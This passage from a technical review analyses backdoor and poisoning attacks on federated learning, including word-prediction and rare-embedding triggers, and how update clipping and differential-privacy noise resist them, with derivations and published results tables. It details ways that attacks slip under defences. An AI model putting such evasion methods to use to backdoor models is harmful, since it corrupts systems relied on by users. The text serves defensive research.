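Sun and colleagues also tested weak differential privacy, which means clipping plus noise far too small for a useful privacy guarantee. At a threshold of 5, where clipping alone had failed, Gaussian noise of 0.025 per coordinate reduced the attack further without much loss of accuracy. (The text calls 0.025 the variance and the figure labels it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16.)

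These results came from one small network, one dataset and one kind of backdoor, so they are limited evidence that clipping is an adequate defence with few drawbacks. Sun and colleagues noted that an attacker might design a better update for a single round, or plan across several rounds. Later attacks revealed a further weakness in clipping, because some backdoors need only a small change to the model or are barely counteracted by honest clients' updates.

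### Backdoors that fit under the threshold

#### Rare inputs

Honest clients' updates do little to counteract the edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* because the backdoors' inputs are so rare. The attackers, like Sun's, kept each update within the clipping threshold, which was 2 for photographs and digits and 1.5 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. In the tests on photographs and tweets, ten clients took part in each round and one of them was an attacker every tenth round, equivalent to 1% of clients being malicious.

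Attackers who controlled their updates got past clipping and the four other defences in the comparison. Attackers who could only poison their data also got past clipping, probably because they built up the backdoor over many rounds. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor took longer to form, but it still formed with enough training. Giving honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, weakened the attack, but it remained fairly strong.

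A theorem in the same paper helps explain why the required change can be small. Suppose alterations of size at most $\epsilon$ (not the privacy parameter) are enough to make the network give the attacker's answers on $n$ rare inputs. Under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same answers on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights of a single layer by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho},$$

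while outputs on the ordinary training data stay the same. Here ρ measures how distinct the network's internal representations of all these inputs are from one another. If the model is easy to fool and the rare inputs look different from ordinary ones, the backdoored model may be very close to the honest one. The distance of 6 in the earlier example is therefore not typical of every backdoor, and a server cannot know the right distance without knowing the backdoor.

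#### Rarely updated parameters

An attacker can also target parameters that honest training is less likely to overwrite. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Neurotoxin, an attack published in 2022, as confining the malicious update to such parameters. The aim is to make the backdoor last longer, which also helps the attacker under clipping because each malicious update is small and its effect has to last until the next one.

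The embeddings of rare words in a language model are a clear example of such parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model stores for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and honest clients barely change the embedding of a word that almost never occurs in their text. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used meaningless fragments such as "cf" as triggers and built the backdoor entirely in the embeddings of those fragments. Averaging still divides the attacker's change by $m$, but the honest updates do not counteract it. The attacker also used earlier global models in training so that the backdoor would keep working as the rest of the network changed.

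Yoo and Kwak tested this on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, with 100 clients, ten per round and 1% of clients malicious. Without a defence, the model put 87% to 98% of posts containing the triggers in the attacker's chosen category, depending on how the data were divided, and accuracy on normal posts did not change noticeably. They then looked for a clipping threshold that did not reduce normal accuracy and chose 0.5, which disrupted the backdoor somewhat during training but left its final success rate nearly the same. Lower thresholds weakened the backdoor but also reduced normal accuracy.

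The server's momentum of 0.9 makes the clipping bound in this experiment looser than it looks. The server carried 90% of each round's movement into the next, so in the usual form of momentum, a contribution to one round eventually moves the model by $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ times its original length. One malicious participation could therefore move the model by up to 0.5 in total, rather than $0.5/10 = 0.05$.

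Taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter, instead of the mean, can counter the rare-word attack. Almost all honest changes to a trigger's embedding are close to zero, so the median discards the attacker's change. Yoo and Kwak found that this worked until about 20% of clients were malicious, but it made training four to five times slower.

#### A trigger fitted to the model

DOPA also reduces the necessary change, by adjusting the trigger so that the model already comes close to responding to it. Most backdoor attacks instead fix a trigger, such as a white square, and push the model until it responds. In DOPA, the attacker trains several copies of the global model under different conditions, to imitate the variety among honest clients, and looks for a small patch that works on all of them.

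Qin and colleagues tested DOPA on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, one of them malicious, and ten selected per round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so the malicious client would take part about five times on average. They compared DOPA with Neurotoxin and with A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger. The table gives attack success rates just after the attack ended.

| Attack | Malicious clients (of 100) | No defence | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 |
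|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.4% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

Clipping nearly eliminated Neurotoxin in this setting. However, Qin and colleagues note that Neurotoxin needs a longer attack and more malicious clients, and it did better when they gave it more time. The stricter threshold also sharply reduced A3FL, but DOPA remained effective at both thresholds. If clients hold equal amounts of data, five participations at a threshold of 0.1 can move the model by at most 0.05 in total.

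This is partly because the trigger often works without a backdoor. Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to a model that had not been attacked, and it worked on 50.4% of inputs. To that extent DOPA is an adversarial example, which attacks a finished model, so limiting training updates cannot prevent it. The 90.6% figure therefore overstates how much of the attack got past clipping.

Tiny ImageNet, a second dataset with more varied pictures, is more informative because the trigger did little by itself there. When a strict defence called Krum filtered the updates, the attack's success rate was 0.9%. With clipping it was 90.5%, so the small malicious updates must have caused most of the attack's success on that dataset.

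### How many malicious clients are realistic

These attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled about 1% of clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this share is far too high for a real phone network. Gboard had about a billion installations, so the 25% of malicious clients assumed in some earlier research would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

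Their case for the lower figure is mostly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, avoid detection by security software, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app company might reach a large share of phones, but could probably control the server too, and then clipping by the server would give no protection.

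In tests of clipping on three datasets with at least 1,000 clients, attackers who knew the threshold reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when up to 1% of clients were malicious. More elaborate defences did no better at these levels and needed more computation. Krum-style rules compare every pair of updates, which becomes slow with thousands of clients per round, while clipping takes about as much work as plain averaging.

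The main limitation here is that all of these attacks were untargeted. They tried to lower overall accuracy, so every honest client had data that counteracted them. A backdoor on rare inputs or rare words meets much less opposition, and a small total change to the model may be enough. Even the untargeted attacks had some effect when they ran for longer. With 0.1% of clients malicious for 5,000 rounds, the strongest attack reduced accuracy under clipping by just under five points, while two more resource-intensive defences prevented any loss.

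The backdoor experiments have the opposite limitation, since their share of malicious clients is 100 or more times Shejwalkar's figure for model poisoning. Yoo and Kwak came closest to a realistic share. Their attack exceeded 90% success with 0.1% of clients malicious, on the simpler task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With ten clients per round and 200 rounds, malicious clients would take part about twice in total. But they ran this test without clipping, and 0.1% is still ten times Shejwalkar's figure.

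With 0.01% of clients malicious and $S = 3$, the bound limits the average push to a total of 1.5 over 5,000 rounds. That is well short of the distance of 6 in the earlier example, but more than the 0.5 that DOPA had available at a threshold of 1.0. Lengths in different models are not directly comparable, and honest training has much longer to undo the damage in 5,000 rounds than in 50. The argument from realistic numbers is therefore good evidence that clipping protects a large phone network against untargeted attacks and common-input backdoors. It gives some reason for optimism about rare-input backdoors, but does not show that clipping stops them.

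The argument depends on having many clients. In a group of 20 banks, one malicious bank is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because the participants have contracts with each other and professionally maintained systems. If a bank turns malicious or loses control of its systems, however, clipping offers much less protection than it does when the clients are phones.

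### Why clipping alone leaves a gap

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested clipping with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full information, including the defence's settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. One malicious client defeated clipping, with an attack success rate of 90.5% and main-task accuracy of 87.9%. With eight, the success rate was almost 100%.

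The attacker in this test has full information but needs very little of it to attack clipping. The attacker trains a backdoored update and scales it to length exactly $S$. An attacker who doesn't know $S$ can send a much longer update, which the server then shortens to $S$. The large share of malicious clients is less realistic than the full information, at least for phones.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the result with a general theory of backdoor defences, based on how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Defences that filter or limit updates work best against large deviations, because they have to let small ones through for the model to learn anything new from honest clients. Defences that repair the model afterwards, for example by training it further on a small set of trusted data, work best against small deviations, because a large change is hard to remove without damaging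 the model. An attacker facing only one kind of defence can choose a deviation that the defence handles badly.

The theory fits filtering better than it fits clipping. It predicts that filtering removes the backdoor whenever the deviation is large enough. Clipping shortens large updates to the bound $S$ instead of removing them, so an update of length $100S$ has exactly the same effect as one of length $S$ in the same direction. The longer update therefore succeeds whenever the shorter one does.

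Some evidence supports the recommendation to combine clipping with a repair step. When Fenaux and colleagues added a repair step that used 2,000 trusted images, the attacker needed four malicious clients out of 20 instead of one, and the success rate with four was 67.9%. Three other combinations, which used filtering instead of simple clipping, resisted the attack even with eight malicious clients. Such a repair step requires the server to have trusted data that resemble the clients' private data, which are easier to obtain for photographs than for private messages.

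### Choosing the threshold

Lowering $S$ is the obvious response to these attacks. How much this helps depends on whether $S$ is above or below the length of honest updates. In Sun's experiment, most honest updates were shorter than 2, so lowering $S$ from 10 to 3 restricted the attacker and hardly affected honest clients.

Once every update is longer than $S$, the server cuts all of them to the same length, and lowering $S$ further slows honest and malicious clients equally, much as a lower learning rate would. Clipping also limits honest training, because the average update can never be longer than $S$. At $S = 0.1$, a model that has to move a distance of 6 needs at least 60 rounds, even if every client is honest and they all agree on the direction.

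Qin and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.1 against an attack of only 50 rounds. Strict clipping looks effective against such a short attack because the attacker runs out of time. They also started from a model that had already finished most of its training, so clipping could do little harm by slowing honest learning. Fenaux and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to stop their attack would greatly reduce accuracy.

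An operator cannot copy a clipping threshold from another system, because whether a threshold is strict or loose depends on the size of the honest updates in the same system. McMahan and colleagues used 15 in their user-level keyboard experiment, a threshold of 3 worked in Sun's test on digits, and Yoo and Kwak chose 0.5. These thresholds depend on the size of the network, the learning rate and the amount of local training.

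#### Clients with unusual data

Clipping can also shrink honest updates. A client with unusual handwriting or an uncommon dialect often sends a longer update because the global model fits its data less well. If the update has length 6 and the threshold is 2, clipping scales it to a third of its length before averaging. An attacker who plans for the threshold can fit as much of the backdoor as possible into the permitted length, but an honest client trains normally and loses the excess.

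*Attack of the Tails* measured a harsher version of this problem with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. In one test, ten honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of the Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker was using, but Krum never selected their updates. In another, Krum rejected the updates of an honest client with 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, so the final model classified those planes poorly. Clipping is milder because it shortens an unusual update but still counts it. Still, these tests show how a defence against rare-input backdoors can also keep out the correct information about rare inputs that would have repaired the backdoor.

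#### Thresholds that follow the updates

A fixed threshold also becomes looser over time, because honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges while the attacker can keep using the full length $S$. The server can instead set $S$ from the updates, for example at their median length, as Geyer and colleagues did in their private training algorithm. The threshold then falls as honest updates shrink.

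Malicious clients can influence a median, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the clients in a round are malicious and all send very long updates. The median of all the lengths then sits at the honest clients' percentile

$$\frac{0.5}{1-f}.$$

If 5% of clients are malicious and send very long updates, the threshold $S$ rises from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of honest lengths. If 40% are malicious, it rises to the 83rd. If that 40% send very short updates instead, the threshold falls to the 17th percentile, which slows learning from honest clients. The same limits apply if the server adjusts $S$ gradually from round to round to keep half of the reported lengths below it. A threshold based on the mean length would be much worse, since one enormous update could raise it without limit.

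An attacker who cannot manipulate the threshold can still poison the model by sending an update of exactly the median length. Fenaux and colleagues attacked FLAME, a 2022 defence that discards updates pointing in unusual directions, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. They made each malicious update as long as the median allowed and kept its direction close to that of the honest updates. The attack's success rate was 55.6% with two malicious clients out of 20 and 98.3% with eight.

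For their tests, Qin and colleagues built another adaptive defence, which suppresses updates too far from the median of each parameter. On CIFAR-10 with one malicious client, DOPA still reached 100% and A3FL 96%. On Tiny ImageNet the same defence reduced DOPA to 50.7%, compared with 90.5% under ordinary clipping.

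## How noise acts on what clipping lets through

After clipping, an attacker can still send updates of length $S$ in any direction. User-level training then adds random noise to the sum of the updates, which can mask a small malicious contribution but not a large one. The rough model below, which is not a published result, estimates how large the contribution must be to exceed the noise. It assumes that updates add up linearly from round to round and that honest clients' updates do not counteract the attacker's.

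### Why the clipping threshold cancels

Let $k$ now be the total number of malicious clients among the $N$, rather than the number in one round. Whenever the server selects a malicious client, that client sends an update of length $S$, always in the same direction.

1. Each client takes part in about $qT$ of the $T$ rounds, and each participation moves the model by $S/m$. Together, the attackers move it by about $kqTS/m$.
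2. In each round, the noise moves the model along the attackers' direction by a random amount with standard deviation $zS/m$. These amounts are independent and partly cancel, so their total after $T$ rounds has a standard deviation of $zS\sqrt{T}/m$.

The ratio of the attackers' push to the noise is therefore

$$\frac{kqTS/m}{zS\sqrt{T}/m} = \frac{kq\sqrt{T}}{z}.$$

The threshold $S$ cancels because raising it increases the size of the malicious updates and the noise in the same proportion. Longer training favours the attackers because the total effect of their updates grows with $T$, while the total noise grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

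With $q = 0.01$, $T = 2{,}000$ and $z = 1$, the ratio is 0.45 for one attacker, 4.5 for ten and 45 for a hundred. Suppose the backdoor appears once the model has moved far enough in the attackers' direction, and noise alone would move it that far in 1% of training runs. One attacker raises this to about 3%, and ten raise it to about 98%.

The table applies the same settings to 3,000 clients, 30 of them per round, with a single attacker.

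| Threshold $S$ | Attacker's total push | Noise in that direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 20 | 45 | 0.45 |

$z$ determines how large the attackers' push is relative to the noise, but $S$ still matters because it limits how far they can move the model. A backdoor at a distance of 6 needs 30 attackers at $S = 0.3$ but only three at $S = 3$.

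A loose clipping threshold $S$ harms honest learning without masking the attacker's update any better. An attacker always uses the full length $S$, so its update grows in proportion to the noise. An honest update of length 1 stays at length 1 when the operator raises $S$ from 3 to 30, but the noise becomes ten times as large. Operators therefore have a reason to keep $S$ near the length of honest updates even when noise is the main defence.

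If a fraction $f$ of clients is malicious, then $kq = fm$, so the ratio is $fm\sqrt{T}/z$, which for a given $f$ grows with the number of clients per round, $m$. With ten million phones, 1,000 per round and the same $T$ and $z$, one malicious phone has a ratio of 0.0045, which is negligible. But if 0.01% of phones are malicious, the realistic maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for model poisoning, those 1,000 phones have a ratio of 4.5. Using more phones per round makes the average less noisy, which helps the attackers as well as the honest clients.

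Honest clients' training often undoes part of any displacement. Suppose it undoes a fraction $\lambda$ in each round. Old noise and old malicious updates then both fade, and in a long training run the ratio settles at the same formula with $T$ replaced by about $2/\lambda$, so $S$ still cancels. If honest clients undo 1% per round, $T$ is replaced by about 200, and the ratio for one attacker falls from 0.45 to 0.14. For a backdoor on rare inputs, $\lambda$ may be close to zero because honest data hardly contradict the backdoor.

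### The same ratio roughly sets ε

For a single attacker, the ratio is $q\sqrt{T}/z$, and nearly the same expression determines the privacy guarantee. The connection is easiest to see in the version of differential privacy proposed by Dong, Roth and Su in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which describes privacy by one number, μ. The definition uses two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ. Training satisfies it if telling from the results whether one unit of data was present is at least as hard as telling which distribution a single number was drawn from. This is reasonably hard at μ = 0.5, but so easy at μ = 6 that the definition guarantees almost no privacy.

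Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, applied this to DP-SGD. Over many steps, the small privacy losses add up to something close to a normal distribution, for much the same reason that sums of many small random quantities do (the central limit theorem). The same calculation works for user-level training if each client enters a round independently with probability $q$. It gives

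$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/z^2} - 1)}.$$

When $z$ is large, $e^{1/z^2} - 1$ is close to $1/z^2$ and the formula reduces to $q\sqrt{T}/z$. The clipping threshold does not appear here either. In the running example, μ is 0.59, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.4 at δ = $10^{-5}$. The attacker's ratio, by comparison, is 0.45.

μ and the attacker's ratio are similar because detecting a client and using it to influence the model both require its update to stand out from the noise. They diverge when there is little noise. At $z = 0.5$, μ is 3.3 but the attacker's ratio is only 0.9. The privacy analysis assumes an observer who sees the model after every round and can spot the rounds in which the client took part, whereas the attacker's ratio concerns only the total after the last round. A large ε can therefore overstate what one attacker can do to the final model.

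*Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves that a guarantee of μ for one unit becomes $k\mu$ for $k$ units, just as $k$ attackers multiply the ratio by $k$. In the running example, ten malicious clients together have μ = 5.9, close to the level at which differential privacy guarantees almost nothing, even though the guarantee for each client alone is reasonably strong.

### A whole client against record-level noise

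Record-level training uses noise of a size that hides one record, and a malicious client can contribute a whole batch of them. Take the one-step version, in which each selected client computes one noisy gradient per round. Suppose one client has a batch of $L$ records, all poisoned, with gradients that all point the same way. Their clipped sum has length $LC$. The separate noise from the $m$ clients adds up to a standard deviation of $zC\sqrt{m}$. The ratio for a round in which the malicious client takes part is

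$$\frac{LC}{zC\sqrt{m}} = \frac{L}{z\sqrt{m}}.$$

With $L = 50$, $m = 30$ and $z = 1$, this is about 9. A single poisoned record in the batch would have a ratio of 0.18, so the noise hides the record well but not the client. In user-level training, the ratio for one malicious client in one round is $S/(zS) = 1/z$, which is 1 at the same $z$. (An equal $z$ does not mean an equal ε, since the two guarantees concern different units and sampling rates.)

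Over all of training, both figures are multiplied by $q\sqrt{T}$. With $q = 0.01$ and $T = 2{,}000$, one fully poisoned client reaches a ratio of 4.1 under record-level noise and 0.45 under user-level noise. In the earlier example, where noise alone produces the backdoor in 1% of runs, the client raises that chance to 96% under record-level noise and 3% under user-level noise.

The comparison depends on the number of clients, $m$, that add noise in each round. With 2,500 clients, $\sqrt{m}$ is 50 and the record-level ratio falls to 1, the same as at user level. With five hospitals, the ratio is 22. Record-level privacy is most common in small groups of organisations, where its noise does least to hide a malicious member.

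Taking several local steps helps the attacker further. If a client takes $E$ local steps before sending its update, and its poisoned gradients keep pointing the same way, their sum grows in proportion to $E$ while the noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{E}$. A hundred steps therefore multiply the ratio of poisoned signal to noise by 10. An honest client gains less because its gradients partly cancel.

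An operator could mask a client's entire contribution by multiplying $z$ by $L$, but this amounts to adding user-level noise and limits what the model can learn from honest clients just as much.

### Tests that varied clipping and noise separately

#### Federated word prediction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran an early test of clipping and noise against their word-prediction backdoors, with 1,000 clients in a round. The attackers knew the clipping threshold and scaled their updates to fit within it. The server added noise to the average, and the researchers measured the backdoor after one round. The backdoor remained effective when at least 5% of the clients in the round were malicious, though it worked much better for some sentences than others. It was more sensitive to clipping than to noise.

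The simplified model gives the same ordering. In one round, 50 attackers with a clipping threshold of 15 can move the average by $50 \times 15/1{,}000 = 0.75$. If the reported noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1 are standard deviations, they correspond to noise multipliers of 0.67 and 6.7. The ratio of the attackers' push to the noise would then be 75 at the lower level and 7.5 at the higher. Both ratios are large enough for the push to stand out clearly, whereas a strict threshold directly limits which backdoors the attackers can reach.

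That limit depended on the words in the backdoor sentence. In a separate measurement, where the attacker multiplied its update by 80, the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of length 53. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" reduced this to 27, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 90. In the privacy experiment, five of the ten backdoor sentences needed updates longer than 15, so the test with varying noise did not include them.

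At a noise level of 0.1, the backdoor still worked 25% of the time. This is lower than expected from a ratio of 7.5, and general damage to the model is a likely reason. The word predictor that Naseri and colleagues later used in a similar test had ten million parameters. In a model of that size, noise of 0.1 in each parameter has a total length of about 316, while the average of the clipped updates cannot be longer than 15. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the thresholds and noise levels that stopped the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

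#### Randomness that does not scale with the threshold

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found a more direct exception to the cancellation. It used poisoned records to measure how much DP-SGD reveals about its training data at clipping thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 and several noise levels. The measured leakage depended more on the threshold than on the noise, although the formula for ε includes the noise multiplier and not the threshold.

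Lowering the threshold reduced the leakage only when training runs started from different random parameters. The reason seems to be that random starting parameters add variation to the final model that does not shrink with the threshold, so the smaller shift caused by the poisoning is harder to detect. The same should hold in federated learning for other randomness that $S$ does not control, so a low threshold may hide an attacker somewhat better than the simple ratio implies.

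#### One poisoned record or several

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, varied the clipping and the noise in DP-SGD in centralised training. In their targeted attacks, the attacker adds correctly labelled records that look harmless but make the retrained model misclassify one chosen test example. The table gives results for a simple classifier of shopping records.

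| Defence | One poisoned record: success | Several poisoned records: success | Average number needed when using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Clipping only, $C = 0.1$ | 9% | above 94% | 5.4 |
| Clipping at $C = 4$, noise with $z = 0.4$ | not reported | 7% | 27.5 |

Clipping worked well against an attack that used a single record, but an attacker could get around it by adding a few more. Noise stopped the attack that used several records, but at $z = 0.4$ the classifier lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

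Hong and colleagues suggest that noise stops the gradients of several poisoned records from pointing in a similar direction. The DP-SGD formula allows a simpler explanation. Clipping limits the combined contribution of $j$ poisoned records in a batch to $jC$, so the attacker can make up for a low $C$ by getting more poisoned records into the batch. Once training adds noise with standard deviation $zC$, that contribution also has to be large relative to the noise. The ratio between them is at most $j/z$, which does not depend on $C$.

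Adding noise made clipping less effective against an attack that randomly changed labels to lower overall accuracy. When the attacker added poisoned records equal to 40% of the clean data, a clipping threshold of 4 without noise cut the relative accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Neither clipping nor noise helped against a stronger attack on overall accuracy, which repeated a few unrealistic examples thousands of times.

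None of these defence tests used a backdoor trigger, but Hong and colleagues examined gradients from images with a trigger, a white square in one corner. These gradients were much longer than clean ones at first, and the difference faded as the model learned the trigger. Clipping at a length typical of clean gradients would therefore slow the learning of such a backdoor mainly at the start.

#### A backdoor trigger in centralised training

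Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested trigger backdoors in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They took a network already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a small patch on half the training images in one class and changed their labels. Without a defence, the model was 91.2% accurate and the attack succeeded on 98.1% of patched test images.

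More noise at a fixed clipping threshold reduced both accuracy and attack success. The accuracy lost for the same reduction in attack success depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and was smaller with plain gradient descent than with an adaptive optimiser.

Changing the threshold at a fixed noise multiplier had no such regular effect. With a low learning rate, a very small threshold left attack success high. Razmi and colleagues speculate that training was then too slow and noisy for the model to learn the ordinary images, but that it could still learn a patch that looked the same every time. These results are what one would expect if $C$ cancels. Once nearly all gradients are longer than $C$, lowering $C$ scales down the gradients and the noise together, as a lower learning rate would.

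In a weaker attack, with patches on 10% of the class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success to at most 1% and lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points, to 88.7%. This is far better protection than the privacy guarantee can explain. Ten percent of a class is 500 training images, and group privacy turns ε = 2 for one image into ε = 1,000 for all of them. The protection must come from how clipping and noise affect this particular attack, so a differently designed backdoor might succeed more often at the same ε.

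PATE with its noise switched off gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance in their comparison. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label examples for a final model, usually with added noise to provide differential privacy. Discarding examples on which too few teachers agreed removed most of the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Limiting the effect of a few poisoned records therefore doesn't require noise, and methods without it may lose less accuracy.

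### Noise too small for privacy

Many federated experiments use weak differential privacy, with much less noise than in the tests above. In a typical setting, Sun and colleagues used $S = 5$, noise of 0.025 per coordinate and 30 clients per round. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise in the sum of the updates divided by $S$, so it depends on where the server adds the noise, which Sun and colleagues do not specify. The table treats 0.025 as a standard deviation and gives the ε for a client that takes part in one round, at δ = $10^{-5}$.

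| Where the server adds the noise | Noise in the sum | Noise multiplier $z$ | ε for one participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sum of updates | 0.025 | 0.005 | about 21,000 |
| To each of the 30 updates | 0.14 | 0.027 | about 820 |
| To the average | 0.75 | 0.15 | about 50 |

Later work has used more than one of these options. *Venomancer* (2024) adds noise to each client's update, with a default standard deviation of 0.002, and notes that the noise is not meant for privacy. *Attack of the Tails* and *FLAME* (2021) add noise to the combined global model, which has the same effect as adding it to the average. The noise multipliers in the table differ by a factor of 30, so two papers that both report "σ = 0.025" may have tested quite different defences.

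Even the smallest ε in the table, 50, is useless as a guarantee, because it allows one client to make an outcome about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely. A client sending a full-length update shifts the sum by 5, while the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.75, so the client stands out by more than six standard deviations in a single round. The guarantee has therefore already failed after one participation. Naseri and colleagues attribute the large ε of weak differential privacy to losses that add up over many rounds, which do increase ε further.

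The amount of noise also depends on whether 0.025 is the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance and the server added the noise to the average, $z$ would be 0.95, about as much noise as McMahan and colleagues used for real privacy. Sun and colleagues describe the noise as small, so 0.025 seems more likely to be the standard deviation.

Sun and colleagues found that adding weak noise reduced the attack more than clipping alone did, although the simple ratio implies that such noise should do almost nothing. By that ratio, an attacker present in every round would stand out by a factor of at least $6.7\sqrt{T}$, or 67 after 100 rounds. Something outside the model must explain the discrepancy, most plausibly that the main task and the backdoor recover differently from damage. Noise disturbs every parameter, and after each round hundreds of honest examples help to repair the main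 task, while only the attacker repairs the backdoor, using an update whose size the clipping threshold already limits.

If this explanation is right, weak noise should help most against fragile backdoors and least against those that tolerate small changes to the parameters. The amount of noise needed would also vary with the attack. *FLAME* says that finding suitable clipping and noise levels is not straightforward, and Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing them.

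### What the noise costs in accuracy

Noise affects the attack in only one direction, whereas the main task depends on all the parameters. With $d$ parameters, the total length of the noise in one round is about $zS\sqrt{d}/m$. For a million parameters, this is 1,000 times the noise in any single direction. An operator who raises $z$ until it hides a group of attackers therefore also moves the model a long way in directions unrelated to the attack.

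Much of that movement is harmless, and using more clients per round reduces it. In a network with a million parameters, the noise of 0.003 per parameter from McMahan's keyboard experiment would have a total length of 3, against a clipping threshold of 15. With 100 clients per round instead of 5,000, and the same $S$ and $z$, the total length would be 150.

Noise also becomes more harmful as training goes on. Hong and colleagues note that gradients from clean data shrink as the model learns, while DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass over the data. An attacker would have to poison a large share of the data to manipulate that average, but the privacy guarantee would be lost because the amount of noise would depend on private data.

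Easy tasks can tolerate a fair amount of noise. Bu and colleagues trained digit classifiers with DP-SGD and reached 98.0% accuracy at $z = 0.5$ (ε of about 31) and 96.6% at $z = 1.1$ (ε of about 2.3), although the first run trained for longer. The drop is small because thousands of examples of each digit affect the model in much the same way.

Knowledge that only a few clients hold has no such advantage. In the simplified model, ten honest speakers of a rare dialect have a ratio of at most $10q\sqrt{T}/z$, the same as ten attackers. In practice their ratio is lower, because their updates do not all point the same way or reach the full length $S$. Noise strong enough to hide ten coordinated attackers will therefore also hide what those ten speakers could have taught the model, and average test accuracy may barely fall.

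## Both levels tested against the same backdoors

In the main experiment comparing the two levels directly, Naseri and colleagues tested record-level training, user-level training, clipping alone (which they call norm bounding) and weak differential privacy against the same four backdoors. They concluded that both levels resist backdoors better than the two simpler defences, and that user-level privacy does best. Their figures support the ranking of the two levels, but it is much less clear from them whether the privacy noise was worth adding to clipping.

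### One attacker in every round

Two of the backdoors were the white pixel and the red cars described earlier. The third was meant to make a word predictor trained on Reddit comments complete three sentences about London with the attacker's words, such as "people in London are aggressive". The fourth was meant to make a classifier of tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset label any tweet containing "I feel great" as negative.

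EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was divided among 2,400 clients with 100 images each, and 24 clients took part per round. CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, with ten per round; Reddit had 51,548, with about ten per round; and Sentiment140 had 660,120, with about 100 per round. One client in every round was malicious. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

The table gives attack success, then main-task accuracy, in percent. For Reddit it gives the range over the three sentences.

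| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 78–83 / 19 | 95 / 80 |
| Clipping only | 7 / 90 ($S=3$); 37 / 90 ($S=5$) | 26 / unchanged ($S=10$) | 60–70 / 20 ($S=10$) | 43 / 80 ($S=15$) |
| Weak differential privacy | 16 / 90 | 14 / not stated | 55–60 / 17 | 35 / not stated |
| Record-level, stricter | 10 / 62 (ε = 3) | 10 / 67 (ε = 2.5) | 43–55 / 15 (ε = 1.7) | 20 / 58 (ε = 1.9) |
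| Record-level, looser | 47 / 82 (ε = 7.5) | 43 / 79 (ε = 7) | not run | not stated |
| User-level, stricter | 6 / 78 (ε = 3) | 8 / 78 (ε = 2.8) | 39–50 / 16 (ε = 1.2) | 15 / 55 (ε = 2.2) |
| User-level, looser | 38 / 83 (ε = 8) | 48 / 82 (ε = 6) | not run | not stated |

Both levels weakened every attack, but by very different amounts. On Reddit, the closest of the four datasets to a real phone keyboard, the backdoor sentences still worked 39% to 55% of the time. At the looser settings, attacks on digits and photographs also succeeded 38% to 48% of the time.

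User-level privacy generally gave the better combination of resistance and accuracy. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-10, where record-level training at ε = 7 and user-level training at ε = 2.8 had almost the same accuracy (79% and 78%), but the attack succeeded 43% of the time against record-level training and 8% against user-level training. On EMNIST, the two looser settings had similar accuracy, and their attack success rates were closer (47% and 38%). On Sentiment140, user-level training had lower attack success but also slightly lower accuracy.

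### What the noise added to clipping

User-level training combines clipping with noise, so the fairest way to test the noise is to compare user-level training with clipping alone at the same threshold. Naseri and colleagues list hyperparameters that allow this comparison for three of the datasets. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the server added user-level noise.

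| Dataset and threshold | Clipping only | With weak noise | With user-level noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, $S=3$ | 7% | not run | 6% ($z=2.5$) | 12 |
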